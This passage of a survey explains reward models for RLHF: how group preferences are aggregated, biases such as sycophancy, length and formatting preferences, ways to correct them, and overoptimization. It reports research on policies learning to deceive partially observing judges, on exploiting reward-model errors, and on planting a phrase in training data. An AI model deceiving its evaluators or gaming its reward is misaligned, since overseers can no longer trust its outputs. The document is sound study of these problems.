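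A developer can then train on a low percentile of the distribution instead of its mean. For a second version of the method, using the 1st percentile cut the share of jailbreaks in which the harmful answer scored higher from 32.1% to 13.4%, while accuracy on helpfulness stayed at 66.2%. For the ordinary model, the harmful answer scored higher in 25.1% of jailbreaks, and accuracy on helpfulness was 68.2%. Using a low percentile gives a near-veto to any group that dislikes a completion, whether or not its objection is good.

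**Separate reward models for groups.** In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) built a dataset in which a majority wanted movie reviews with positive sentiment and a minority wanted concise ones. A policy trained with a single reward model wrote very positive text and ignored conciseness. They also proved a lower bound on the gap between the single reward model and a group's own reward model. The bound rises as the group's preferences become more distinctive and as its share of the data falls.

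Their alternative learns several reward models from the pooled choices with a method called expectation-maximization. It alternates between estimating which group each choice belongs to and refitting each group's model. The policy then maximizes the reward of whichever group is worst off:

max over π of the minimum over groups u of E[r_u(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref).

This objective compares scores across groups, but preference data don't give those scores a common zero. Suppose the first group's model scores two completions 5 and 4, and the second group's model scores them 1 and 2. The second group has the lower score for both completions, so the objective favors the second completion, which that group prefers. Adding 10 to all of the second model's scores changes none of its predicted preferences, but the first group now has the lower scores, so the objective favors the first completion. The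 groups' scores therefore need a shared baseline, such as a reference response, and even then a one-point difference may not mean the same thing for both groups.

Halpern and colleagues describe a way to fit a small set of reward models that reflects the split in a population's preferences, without sorting people into named groups. If 70% of people prefer answer A, models with 70% of the total weight score A higher. The developer can show users several answers, pick the model that fits a given user, or sample among the resulting policies. A developer could also fit a separate reward model to each user, but that may reinforce what the person already believes.

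Nash learning from human feedback trains a policy on predicted preferences between pairs of completions, without turning them into scores. It looks for a policy whose completions are preferred at least half the time over those of any other policy. In the color example, that policy always answers blue. The method also works when preferences form a cycle, with majorities preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, which no set of scores can match. The policy then gives each of the three answers some of the time.

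Halpern and colleagues report a worst-case guarantee for this method. Utilities run from 0 to 1, and η measures how consistently people choose the completion with the higher utility. For large η, the best possible policy gives people at most about η/2 times the average utility that Nash learning gives them. For a Bradley-Terry reward without a KL penalty, this factor can be about η or higher. Both factors grow with η because people who always choose their favorite reveal nothing about how strongly they prefer it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) cautions that some of the work connecting these alternatives to voting theory isn't yet settled practice.

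Better data could help as much as better rules. One comparison per person can't distinguish an indifferent population from one split between two strongly opposed camps. Under fairly mild assumptions, two comparisons per person can, because a person's camp affects both answers and makes them correlated. InstructGPT's labelers ranked several completions at a time, so OpenAI collected more of this information than its reward model used.

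### Whose opinions do trained reward models match?

*Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) compares seven public reward models with survey respondents. Each model scored every possible answer to each survey question, and Elle converted the scores into probabilities with the Plackett-Luce formula. Comparing these probabilities with people's answers gives a number from 0 (no match) to 1 (a perfect match).

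On PRISM, a dataset with participants from many backgrounds, reward models' match with all respondents combined ranged from 0.732 to 0.930. Some of this range may reflect the scale of the scores. A model with small score gaps gives all answers similar probabilities, which can resemble the responses of a divided public regardless of how the model ranks the answers.

The order of the groups is more informative. On questions from US opinion polls, the reward models most closely matched the opinions of people from the American South and people with less formal education. The seven models ranked the groups similarly, with an average correlation of 0.67. Their rankings were most alike for income groups (0.91) and almost unrelated for citizenship (0.05). Elle found no evidence that instructions in the prompt could steer the models away from their social biases. These models are older, so newer ones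 may match other groups.

Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026), in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, tested 27 reward models and examined five in depth. Leading models tended to give higher scores to sentences that contradict a stereotype about race or religion, but to sentences that match a stereotype about gender or profession. These opposite tendencies can cancel out in an average over all four subjects, making a model look neutral. Among 24 models, RewardBench scores correlated positively with avoiding racial stereotypes (0.56) but negatively with avoiding gender stereotypes (−0.37). Some of these tendencies may come from the underlying language model rather than from people's recorded choices.

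### Choices, preferences, welfare and values

Even a reward model that represented everyone fairly might not represent their values. For example, a labeler might compare two replies to a man who asks whether an herbal pill will cure his insomnia. One reply warmly says yes, and the other says the evidence is weak and suggests seeing a doctor.

The labeler's *choice* is the click that the dataset records. Her *preference* is her ranking of one reply above the other, and her click may not match it if she is tired. The man's *welfare* is how well his life goes, including whether he sleeps better. Her *values* are the standards that give her reasons to prefer one reply, such as honesty or kindness. She may prefer the warm reply and click on it, even though it leaves the man worse off and she would reject it as dishonest if she knew its claim was false.

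Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that preferences are a poor stand-in for values because people construct their preferences from values and other reasons. A preference only ranks one thing above another. If one labeler rejects a reply because it is false and another rejects it because it is too long, their recorded preferences are the same. But the first labeler would accept a long, accurate reply to the next prompt, and the second wouldn't. The records don't show which of these reasons a reward model should generalize from.

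They also doubt that a single number can represent all preferences. Someone may have to choose between a democratic country where she risks severe poverty and a richer country without political freedom. She may find neither option better, without finding them equally good. If they were equally good, a small pay rise in the richer country would make it the better option, but she may still find neither better. Scores can't express this, because if two options have the same score, anything that raises one of them puts it ahead.

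People can also answer a question about preferences in different capacities. In an example from Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, most users say they would enjoy a chatbot that can generate copyrighted short stories. Their answers are good evidence of what they would enjoy, but poor evidence of whether a chatbot should generate the stories, because that also depends on the claims of the stories' writers, who might deserve a veto. Similarly, if most labelers don't notice a certain kind of insult, a majority will rate it harmless. Ouyang and colleagues suggest giving more weight to labelers from a minority group when a text particularly affects that group.

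Preferences also change as people learn, reconsider, and get used to what is available to them. A trained reward model keeps what *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) calls a "static snapshot" of preferences from the time of data collection.

### The score as a proxy for a role

The best defense of reward models also comes from Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, who argue that labelers in RLHF mostly judge whether a response is good *of its kind* rather than report what they want for themselves. Someone can likewise recognize a good wheelchair without wanting one. This fits OpenAI's instructions for its final evaluations, which had labelers ask which output they would rather receive from a customer assistant. On this view, the score only needs to track the standards of a role well enough to be useful, and doesn't need to measure anyone's welfare or deepest values.

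A single number is also easier to justify within a narrow role. People buying groceries readily trade quality against price, and people who want help with math homework can weigh correctness against length. Amazon's shopping assistant comes close to having such a role. Some disagreement among labelers is also less troubling, because pooling their choices is sensible when they apply the same standard and some of them make mistakes.

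Results from Ghazaryan and Dönmez fit the idea that scores are judgments relative to a task. A 70-billion-parameter reward model scored the acceptable action higher in only 39.4% of matched pairs when the same general question came before each everyday moral scenario, but in 99.6% when the prompt included an explicit instruction. The model could apply the moral standard when the prompt asked for it, but it didn't apply that standard to every text it scored.

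The defense is weaker for a general-purpose assistant. Its role covers medical worries, political arguments and requests to harm other people, so deciding what a good assistant does still involves conflicts between values. Someone has to settle these conflicts, and OpenAI ranked helpfulness and harmlessness in two different orders within one project. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think the people affected should negotiate the standards for an assistant, and pooling hired labelers' choices is not such a negotiation.

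A written standard doesn't guarantee that the scores will follow it. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) describes a reward model fitted to choices that Gemma, a Google language model, made using Anthropic's constitution for Claude as its guide. The constitution explicitly discourages sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, but the reward model gave sycophancy a positive weight. The researchers could see this because their reward was a weighted sum of named criteria, whereas an ordinary scalar reward model has no weight labeled "sycophancy" to check. They also trained a version that didn't allow positive weights for undesirable behavior.

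### What the judges can't see

How well the score measures whether a response fills a role also depends on whether labelers can tell when it does. Suppose a fluent answer contains an error that only 20% of labelers notice, and those labelers choose a plainer but correct answer. If 70% of the rest choose the fluent answer, it wins 0.8 × 0.7 = 56% of the comparisons and gets the higher score despite the error. Collecting more labels from the same kind of people would make the 56% estimate more precise but wouldn't correct the ranking.

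Labelers can't judge some of an output's consequences from its text. Ouyang and colleagues at first asked labelers whether an output was potentially harmful, then dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how people would use the output. For example, an insulting paragraph is harmful in a chat with a customer but useful for training a program to detect insults. The researchers replaced the question with narrower ones that labelers could answer from the text, such as whether it contained violent content or denigrated a protected group.

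Long-term effects pose the same problem. A labeler who judges the reply about the herbal pill can only predict how the man will sleep next month, and the reply influences that prediction. *RLHS* (2025) argues that RLHF can therefore reward answers that please people immediately over answers that help them later. It also cites theoretical work suggesting that a policy can learn to deceive judges who don't see everything it does.

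The proposed remedy is to have a language model simulate what happens after the user acts on the answer, and to collect the judgment only then. In experiments with language models in place of human judges, policies trained on this hindsight feedback served users' underlying goals better than policies trained on immediate feedback. But the simulation has to get the outcome right. If the simulating model also wrongly treats the pill as effective, it will show the man sleeping well, and the judge will probably still rate the answer highly.

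## What besides the quality of the completion moves the score?

Labelers who can't check a claim still notice a reply's length, formatting and apparent confidence. These impressions affect their choices, so the reward model learns to score replies partly on the same features. The model also has biases from its earlier training as a language model on other text, and preference data correct only some of them.

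Suppose the final hidden state h contains one number that rises with accuracy and another that rises with length. In every training pair, the preferred answer is both more accurate and longer, by 1 on the accuracy number and by 3 on the length number. The score gap is then w₁ + 3w₂, where w₁ and w₂ are the weights on accuracy and length. Weights of 2 and 0 give a gap of 2, and so do weights of 0.2 and 0.6, so the Bradley-Terry loss is the same for both. In a new pair where the more accurate answer is shorter, by the same amounts, the gap is w₁ − 3w₂. Weights of 2 and 0 still give a gap of 2, which predicts that 88% of people would choose the more accurate answer, while weights of 0.2 and 0.6 give a gap of −1.6, which predicts 17%.

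Training the head from zero would give accuracy a weight of 0.2 and length a weight of 0.6. Each step moves w along the difference between the two hidden states, so the length weight grows three times as fast as the accuracy weight. How strongly h represents each feature depends largely on the base language model. The outcome is usually less extreme in practice, because real datasets contain pairs that break the pattern and training also changes the lower layers. But Lamparth, Fein and colleagues point out in *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) that more data of the same kind doesn't remove the ambiguity. Unlike the prompt offset, the length weight can change which completion of a prompt scores highest.

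### Scoring every one-word answer

If an answer is limited to one token, a researcher can score every possible answer. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) call this exhaustive token search in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*. They had ten open reward models each score every token in its own vocabulary as a reply to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The vocabularies contain about 128,000 tokens for models based on Meta's Llama 3 and 256,000 for those based on Google's Gemma 2.

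Two models from the same developer gave quite different rankings. The Gemma-based model ranked "love", "wonder" and "hope" near the top, while the Llama-based model ranked "freedom" first and "opportunity" and "discovery" highly. The Gemma-based model's lowest-ranked items were mostly slurs and words for violence, while the Llama-based model's were mostly fragments of computer code.

**Framing.** Many tokens scored badly both when the question asked for the greatest thing ever and when it asked for the worst, and a few, including "depends" and "impossible", scored well on both, so the second ranking wasn't simply the reverse of the first. For the greatest thing, scores rose more steeply with emotional tone among positive words than among negative ones in eight of the ten models. For the worst thing, the slope was steeper among negative words in only five of the ten, so this half of the finding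 is weak.

Common English words tended to score higher than rare ones. The effect was statistically significant in all ten models when the question asked for the best thing, in eight for the greatest and in seven for the worst. Positive words are also more common, which could explain the pattern. After Christian and colleagues controlled for emotional tone, the effect was significant in two, five and eight models, respectively. The remaining effect may come from the base model, since language models learn to give common words a higher probability.

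**Identity groups.** To compare the scores with human judgments, the researchers used EloEverything, a website where 12,515 visitors had made 1.8 million choices between things, people and concepts. The visitors ranked "Black people" about 203rd among more than 7,000 items, while the reward models ranked it 6,591st on average. The researchers suspect that harmlessness training is the cause. If names of minority groups appear mostly in rejected texts, the network may learn to give the names themselves low scores. In a search for the lowest-scoring short replies, "Jews" turned up both when the prompt asked for the greatest thing and when it asked for the worst, which fits this explanation better than a judgment about what is great. However, the website's visitors are not a representative sample, and they saw pictures that were not given to the reward models.

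### Values inherited from the base model

In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested whether the contrast between "love" and "freedom" was a quirk of two models or one question. They used the same ten reward models, four based on Gemma and six on Llama, and 54 versions of the question, half asking for something good and half for something bad. Their 263 test words came from a dictionary that psychologists compiled for two broad dimensions of value. Agency covers individual achievement ("success", "skills"), and communion covers relationships ("friends", "love").

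On positive questions, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. On negative questions the pattern reversed, as expected if the scores reflect something like values. The differences were 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations, a medium-sized effect. Even the Llama-based models had more communion words than agency words among their ten top-scoring tokens, with averages of 3.67 and 2.33. For the Gemma-based models the figures were 5 and 0.

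The results were less clear for a second dictionary, of moral terms. Gemma-based models ranked words about loyalty and sanctity higher as answers to both positive and negative questions. If the higher ranking reflected a preference for loyalty, "loyalty" wouldn't also rank higher as the worst thing ever. For these words, the base model may raise the score whatever the question.

### Tracing the difference to its source

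If the reward models inherited the difference, it should already exist in the language models they started from. Christian and colleagues looked at the probabilities that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B gave to 82 of the nouns, and found the same pattern in both the instruction-tuned and the pretrained-only versions.

They also used the idea behind DPO, that the log ratio of two policies acts as a reward. If p and q are the probabilities that Gemma and Llama give a token, log(q/p) is, up to scale and an offset, the reward that would turn Gemma into Llama. This ratio can be enormous for junk tokens that neither model would ever write, so the researchers weighted it by the average probability:

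½(p + q) · log(q/p).

Of the 85,517 tokens ranked this way, "Freedom" came first and "Love" second to last, ahead of only a formatting mark. "Freedom" also ranked above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models, which ranged from 1 to 70 billion parameters, and the difference tended to grow with model size.

The most direct evidence comes from reward models that the researchers trained themselves, starting from the same two small language models and using identical preference pairs and settings for both. With 77,000 pairs from Skywork's collection, the gap between the two models' rankings shrank over roughly the first third of training and then stayed about the same. In runs on 13,000 to 106,000 pairs from another dataset, the gap was smaller when there was more data. The researchers estimate that offsetting the difference takes about 100,000 pairs or more, which is more than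 many developers use. NVIDIA, for example, trained its 72-billion-parameter reward model on 82,000.

Reward models based on Qwen, Alibaba's family of language models, leaned towards communion even more than Gemma's, and training on 100,000 pairs didn't close the gap between them and the other two families. A large gap also remained between two public reward models trained on more than 630,000 pairs. Their developers had added a term to the loss that preserves the base model's ability to generate text, which may have preserved its leanings too. The team's own runs used LoRA, which limits how training can change the network, so full training might need fewer pairs.

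### Do one-word answers say anything about long ones?

People seldom compare one-word answers, so scores for single tokens are partly extrapolation. A policy in training mostly writes paragraphs, where the choice between "love" and "freedom" matters far less than whether the answer is right. Christian and colleagues acknowledge that short answers limit which questions they can study, but they note that the results held across all 54 prompts. Their earlier work also found similar patterns in longer answers, using a search algorithm that repeatedly swapped tokens to maximize or minimize the score.

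This reply helps only a little, because the strings the algorithm found are mostly ungrammatical mixtures of words, emoji and code, unlike anything a policy would normally write. The search also used a Gemma-based model, so it doesn't show that the difference between Gemma and Llama carries over to long text.

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) used five reward models to score 4,800 replies to real users' requests, written by 24 language models. It also measured how much more probable each reply was under one language model than under nine others, as a sign of that model's style. The scores correlated with these measures for every reward model, but the average correlation was only about 0.1, with values of 0.2 to 0.4 for some language models. So familiarity with a style does seem to affect scores for full-length replies, although for most styles it explains only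 about 1% of the variation in their ranking.

### Length, formatting, confidence and agreement

**Length** can raise or lower the score, depending on the model. Fein and colleagues gave the same five reward models a wrong answer to a school mathematics problem, a right answer of similar length, and a padded version of the right answer almost three times as long. An older model built on DeBERTa could barely distinguish the right answer from the wrong one at similar length, but usually chose the right answer once it was padded. Several recent models chose the right answer less often when it was padded. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for long answers, and apparently overcorrected.

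**Formatting** has a large effect. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) rewrote answers as lists while trying to keep the content the same, and reward models chose the list 89.5% of the time. They chose answers that had been made wordier 60.1% of the time.

A **confident tone** helps wrong answers too. Adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to a correct answer lowered the accuracy of Fein and colleagues' five models by an average of 22.6%. When both answers were wrong, all five favored the one without the hedge, although the hedged one is more honest. InstructGPT's reward model may have had the opposite bias, favoring hedged answers.

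**Agreement with the user** is harder to measure, because a reward model that doesn't know the answer might reasonably follow the user's suggestion. Fein and colleagues therefore kept only questions for which the reward model had scored the right answer highest, and then added a suggestion from the user to the prompt. The table shows how often the model favored the suggested answer:

| Reward model | User suggests a wrong answer | User suggests the right answer |
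|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 23.7% | 95.9% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 30.8% | 89.3% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-0.6B | 43.1% | 84.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B model from the Allen Institute for AI | 58.3% | 99.6% |
| DeBERTa model | 63.3% | 60.2% |

A model that ignored the suggestions would have 0% in the middle column and 100% in the last. Sycophancy does not explain every difference from these values. The DeBERTa model abandoned the right answer in 40% of cases where the user had suggested it, so the extra text seems to have disturbed its scores in general. The Allen Institute's model is a clearer case of sycophancy, because it nearly always followed a correct suggestion and usually followed a wrong one.

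In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) tested written-out replies instead of bare answers. For each prompt containing a false belief, they generated 64 replies that endorsed the belief and 64 that corrected it. The endorsing replies had the higher average score on about 30% to 40% of prompts, and on those prompts a policy would learn to agree with the user.

### The labelers' bias or the model's?

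In theory, a reward model can represent its labelers' preferences perfectly and still be sycophantic. Shapira and colleagues prove that with unlimited data and choices that follow the Bradley-Terry model, agreeing replies score higher on average than correcting ones exactly when labelers' average log-odds of choosing the agreeing reply are positive. Corrections can therefore score higher even if labelers usually choose agreement. For example, if labelers choose the agreeing reply 60% of the time in nine pairs and 1% of the time in a tenth, the average log-odds are (9 × 0.41 − 4.60)/10, or about −0.09, so corrections score slightly higher on average.

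Experiments can separate the effects of the preference data and the starting model by changing one and holding the other fixed. Christian's team trained two base models on identical pairs, so the labelers' choices couldn't explain the remaining difference. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, changed both at once. They first trained the starting language model on replies that mostly opened with "Sure, here is the response:". Then they added the phrase to 80% of the preferred replies in the HH-RLHF data and 20% of the rejected ones. When the phrase was also added at random to the test pairs, a standard reward model was 11.4 points less accurate than one trained and tested on the original data. This shows that planting a phrase in the training data can make a reward model less accurate, but not how much each source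 contributed to the drop.

Another approach is to show the same pairs to people and reward models. Bharadwaj and colleagues had a language model rewrite an answer to exaggerate one feature, then undo the exaggeration in a second rewrite. They compared the two rewrites so that any side effects of rewriting would appear in both. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs. The researchers also checked 2,500 pairs from the reward models' training data.

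The results differ by feature. The reward models favored lists about as much as people did, and when only one response in a training pair had a list, labelers had chosen that response 65.5% of the time. The preference for lists therefore seems to come from the labelers. The reward models also favored flattering agreement no more than people did, although general-purpose language models acting as judges chose it 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

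Labelers had chosen the response with more jargon in only 54.4% of the relevant training pairs, but the reward models favored jargon so strongly that their rankings disagreed with the human majority in over half of the test pairs. The same happened with vague answers. The models seem to have turned a slight preference in the data into a strong one. The people in the test may instead have had different tastes from the original labelers. Having the original labelers judge the rewritten pairs would settle this.

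Rewritten text can also be unnatural, so *BiasReducer* (2026) uses real pairs from Chatbot Arena, where users compare chatbots' answers. It selects pairs in which the user rejected a response that was at least 1.3 times as long as the chosen one and at least as heavily formatted. A reward model that scores the longer response higher isn't following that user's taste for length, although the two responses may differ in many other ways.

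### Separating style from content

How to correct a bias depends on where it comes from. Bharadwaj and colleagues trained reward models on extra pairs in which the rejected response had an exaggerated feature. The models' disagreement with people fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon. For lists, it rose from 12.6% to 17.3%, because the models had already matched people's preferences and the new pairs moved them away from those preferences.

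Other methods change the hidden state. Fein and colleagues average the final hidden states of padded and of concise correct answers, and take the difference between the averages as a direction p of length one. They then remove that direction before computing the score:

w·(h − (p·h)p) = w·h − (w·p)(p·h).

The subtracted term is the part of the score that came from the length direction. The method requires no retraining. For the DeBERTa model, the correlation between score and length on RewardBench 2 fell from 0.61 to 0.07, while average accuracy across the five models fell only from 70.1% to 69.3%. The method also reduced the penalty on hedging. It failed for sycophancy, because removing the direction for agreement also made the models less likely to favor a user's correct answer.

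Yang's team wanted a method that doesn't require naming the unwanted features in advance. Their network splits h into two parts, and only the "causal" part feeds the reward head. A penalty limits how much information that part can carry. A second head is trained to predict people's choices from the other part, while the layers below are trained to make this impossible. The network must also be able to reconstruct h from the two parts together, so it can't discard information.

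With the planted phrase, this model lost 1.7 points of accuracy on HH-RLHF, while the standard model lost 11.4. On mathematics problems from unfamiliar datasets, it judged 85.6% of pairs correctly, compared with 83.0% for the standard model. It isn't obvious why the method works. Nothing in the loss marks the phrase as irrelevant, and since the phrase predicts people's choices, one would expect it to end up in the causal part. The limit on information may account for much of the improvement, because an earlier method that relies on such a limit lost only 4.0 points. Yang and colleagues call the two parts causal and non-causal, but preference data alone can't establish which features cause people's choices.

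In *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) use information from outside the preference data. They train a small decoder to reconstruct a representation of the prompt from the response alone. Each training prompt comes with four responses by different writers, so the decoder should learn to rely on what the four share, which is mostly the subject, and to ignore differences in style. The decoder's error, s, is low when a response reflects its prompt. During reward model training, they add k times the difference in s to the score gap in the loss, where k sets the strength of the adjustment. This changes the ideal solution from r to r − k·s, which penalizes responses that stray from the prompt.

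The decoder's error was lower for a preferred answer than for a stylistic rewrite of it 87.7% of the time. It did no better than chance at separating preferred answers from rejected ones, so it measures relevance, not quality. Adding it to a 9-billion-parameter reward model still raised accuracy on the original RewardBench from 83.2% to 86.8%. The decoder also gives a high error to refusals of dangerous requests, as if they were irrelevant, so Lu and colleagues switch the extra term off when the preferred response has a much higher error than the rejected one.

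A successful test of any of these methods can be misleading. Lamparth and colleagues re-examined a published correction that fits a curve of score against length and subtracts that curve from the scores. Across a pool of responses to many prompts, the correction reduced the average correlation between score and length from 0.32 to 0.04. But among responses to the same prompt, all four leading reward models they tested tended to score shorter answers higher after the correction, and in three of them this bias was larger than the original length bias. The pooled correlation mixes differences between prompts with differences between responses to the same prompt, and only the second kind matters for choosing a completion.

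Removing one bias can also strengthen another, because the features overlap. In a sample of 14,375 replies to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, replies that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the rest, so a penalty on length could favor flattery. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 papers on correcting biases, and none reported enough to rule out that one bias had replaced another. In their own training runs, a length penalty shortened the policy's answers from 204 to 170 tokens, but the policy also became more confident and its accuracy on open trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. The same training without the penalty left confidence and accuracy unchanged.

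## What happens when a model is trained hard against the score?

Training against a reward model usually improves a policy's completions at first. If training continues, the score keeps rising, but the quality of the completions levels off and can then fall. This is overoptimization, a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Reward model biases towards lists or flattery make it worse, but it can happen without any systematic bias, because selecting completions for high scores also favors those whose scores are too high by mistake.

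Suppose a completion's score is its true quality plus an error. The two are independent, and each follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The error is zero on average, and the score puts 75% of random pairs in the right order, which is typical of real reward models on human choices. If a developer keeps the best of 16 completions, the winner scores 2.50 on average, but its average quality is only 1.25. The other 1.25 is error. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general formula for this case. With both means at zero, a completion with score s has an expected quality of

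s · Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error)).

The score is therefore too optimistic about every winner, but harder selection still gives better completions.

Now suppose a second score is exactly right for 999 completions in 1,000. The remaining one gets a huge positive error that has nothing to do with its quality. These errors also vary so much in size that when several flawed completions compete, quality has no influence on which one wins. This score puts 99.9% of random pairs in the right order. The table shows the average quality of the winner under each score:

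| Completions sampled | Normal errors (75% accuracy) | Rare huge errors (99.9% accuracy) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 16 | 1.25 | 1.74 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 2.27 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 1.19 |
| 10,000 | 2.72 | 0.00 |

The more accurate score gives better results up to about 350 samples. With 10,000, a flawed completion almost always scores highest, and the result is no better than a completion picked at random. A test on random pairs would hardly reveal the flaw, since only one pair in 500 contains such a completion.

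### Light and heavy tails

The second score is a crude version of a heavy-tailed error, meaning one whose probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential function of x. Normally distributed errors are light-tailed. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that this difference determines whether a KL penalty is reliable.

Their argument starts from a reference policy whose completions have an error above some large number t with probability q. A new policy raises this probability to c/t and otherwise changes nothing. Its average reward goes up by roughly c or more, because an error of at least t now turns up c/t of the time. The KL divergence this takes is about

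(c/t) · log((c/t)/q).

With normal errors, log(1/q) grows like t²/2, so the divergence grows like ct/2 and exploiting rarer errors takes more divergence. With heavy-tailed errors, the divergence shrinks as t grows. If q is 1/t³, for example, raising the average reward by 10 takes a divergence of 0.16 at t = 1,000 and only 0.0025 at t = 100,000. A policy can therefore have an arbitrarily high average reward while staying arbitrarily close to the reference policy. Nearly all its completions are the same as the reference policy's, so its true quality is no higher.

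Kwa and colleagues prove that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, the optimal policy's expected quality instead grows without limit as the penalty weakens.

The first theorem shows only that bad policies exist. Reinforcement learning might never find them, since a policy has to generate a rare completion before training can reinforce it. Kwa and colleagues also tested two public reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The scores looked light-tailed except for the larger model's scores on random tokens, where the evidence was ambiguous. They then searched for token sequences that the larger model scored highly. The best one scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33 for a chatbot's ordinary output, but the chatbot was extremely unlikely to generate it. Generating it 1% of the time would raise the average reward by about 0.02 and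 require a divergence of 13.35.

This is only partly reassuring, because the tests measured the tail of the score, not of the error. The favorable theorem also requires errors to be independent of quality, which Kwa and colleagues doubt is true in practice. For instance, if a confident tone raises the score most when an answer is wrong, the errors depend on quality, and the theorem doesn't apply even if their tails are light.

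### Measuring the decline with a gold reward model

Finding where quality starts to fall requires judging many completions from many stages of training. In 2022, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI found human labels too expensive for this, so they used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as a gold reward model in place of people. It labeled 100,000 pairs of completions, always choosing the one it scored higher, and the researchers trained smaller reward models, or proxies, on these labels. They then optimized a policy against a proxy and measured the result with the gold model.

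The gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, two formulas fitted the gold score:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d).

Here α describes how fast quality rises at first and β how strongly overoptimization lowers it (this β isn't the weight of the KL penalty). For best-of-n, quality peaks at d = α/(2β), so doubling β cuts the KL divergence at the peak to a quarter. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning probably fails near d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

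Larger proxies and more training data gave higher gold scores, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons learned almost nothing. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from training than one with 1.2 billion, but their gold scores peaked at nearly the same KL divergence. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same gold score, so a divergence that indicates mild optimization with reinforcement learning can indicate severe overoptimization with best-of-n.

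The decline also means that the proxies' errors must have had heavier tails than a normal distribution or depended on the content of the completions. Under the simplest explanation, independent normal errors, quality would have kept rising with the proxy score.

The gold model stood in for people in this experiment. It had the same architecture as the proxies, and any mistake it shared with them counted as quality. With human judges, the decline could start earlier.

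Overoptimization also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits methods such as DPO when GPT-4 judges quality. Correcting for length didn't eliminate the overoptimization and may have made it worse.

### How much improvement can a preference dataset support?

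Gao and colleagues couldn't find a clean formula for the effect of the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proposed one in September 2026. If M is the number of comparisons and K the KL divergence that the developer allows, the achievable gain in true quality grows roughly like

√min(log M, K).

The limit is the smaller of the KL budget, which caps how far the policy can move from the reference, and the size of the dataset. Increasing only the larger one doesn't help.

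The theory treats training as a search among many possible responses, whose true rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each response has probability p of being a suitable answer to a given prompt. The upper limit on the gain comes from two separate arguments.

The first concerns the KL budget. The reference policy's choice of response doesn't depend on the rewards, so the reward of the response it picks is a normal draw with variance σ². A standard inequality implies that a policy at KL divergence K from the reference can raise the average reward by at most K/t + tσ²/2, for any positive t. Choosing t to minimize this bound gives a limit of σ√(2K).

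The second concerns the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, and about 2pM of these suit the prompt. The data carry no information about any other response, so picking one of those gains nothing on average. The most a policy can do is find the best of the 2pM, and the expected maximum of m normal draws is at most σ√(2 log m). Together, the two arguments give

gain ≤ σ√(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM))).

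To show that a policy can get close to this limit, Aouad and colleagues take about √(2M) responses and compare every pair, which reveals the complete ranking. For a new prompt, the policy draws about e^K of the suitable responses at random and picks the one that ranks highest. When M and K are both large, its gain is within a factor of about √2 of the limit. Noisy labels that follow the Bradley-Terry model don't change the form of the law, because with enough comparisons, ranking responses by the share they win is still nearly correct.

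The gold model this time had 70 billion parameters, and the proxies were Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. A small chatbot wrote 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, which made 300 pairs per prompt, or 300,000 comparisons. The researchers trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 of these comparisons. They then used each proxy to choose among up to 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts, and recorded the highest average gold reward reached at any sample size.

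For the smallest proxy with noiseless labels, a curve of the form a + b√(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak, compared with 80.3% for a curve in √M and 57.1% for a straight line in M. The first curve explained 98.9% for the middle proxy and about 97% for the largest. When the labels had Bradley-Terry noise, which flipped a third of the choices, it explained about 95% or 96% for the two smaller proxies.

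These results are good evidence that returns to data diminish very quickly, but weaker evidence for the square root. For the smallest proxy, a curve in log M fitted almost as well with noiseless labels (99.0%) and slightly better with noisy ones. The two larger proxies favored the square root when labels were noiseless. Each fit has only ten points. The dataset also grew by adding prompts, so the results can't separate the effect of more comparisons from that of more varied prompts.

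The law implies that buying more labels helps little, because going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 multiplies √(log M) by only 1.4.

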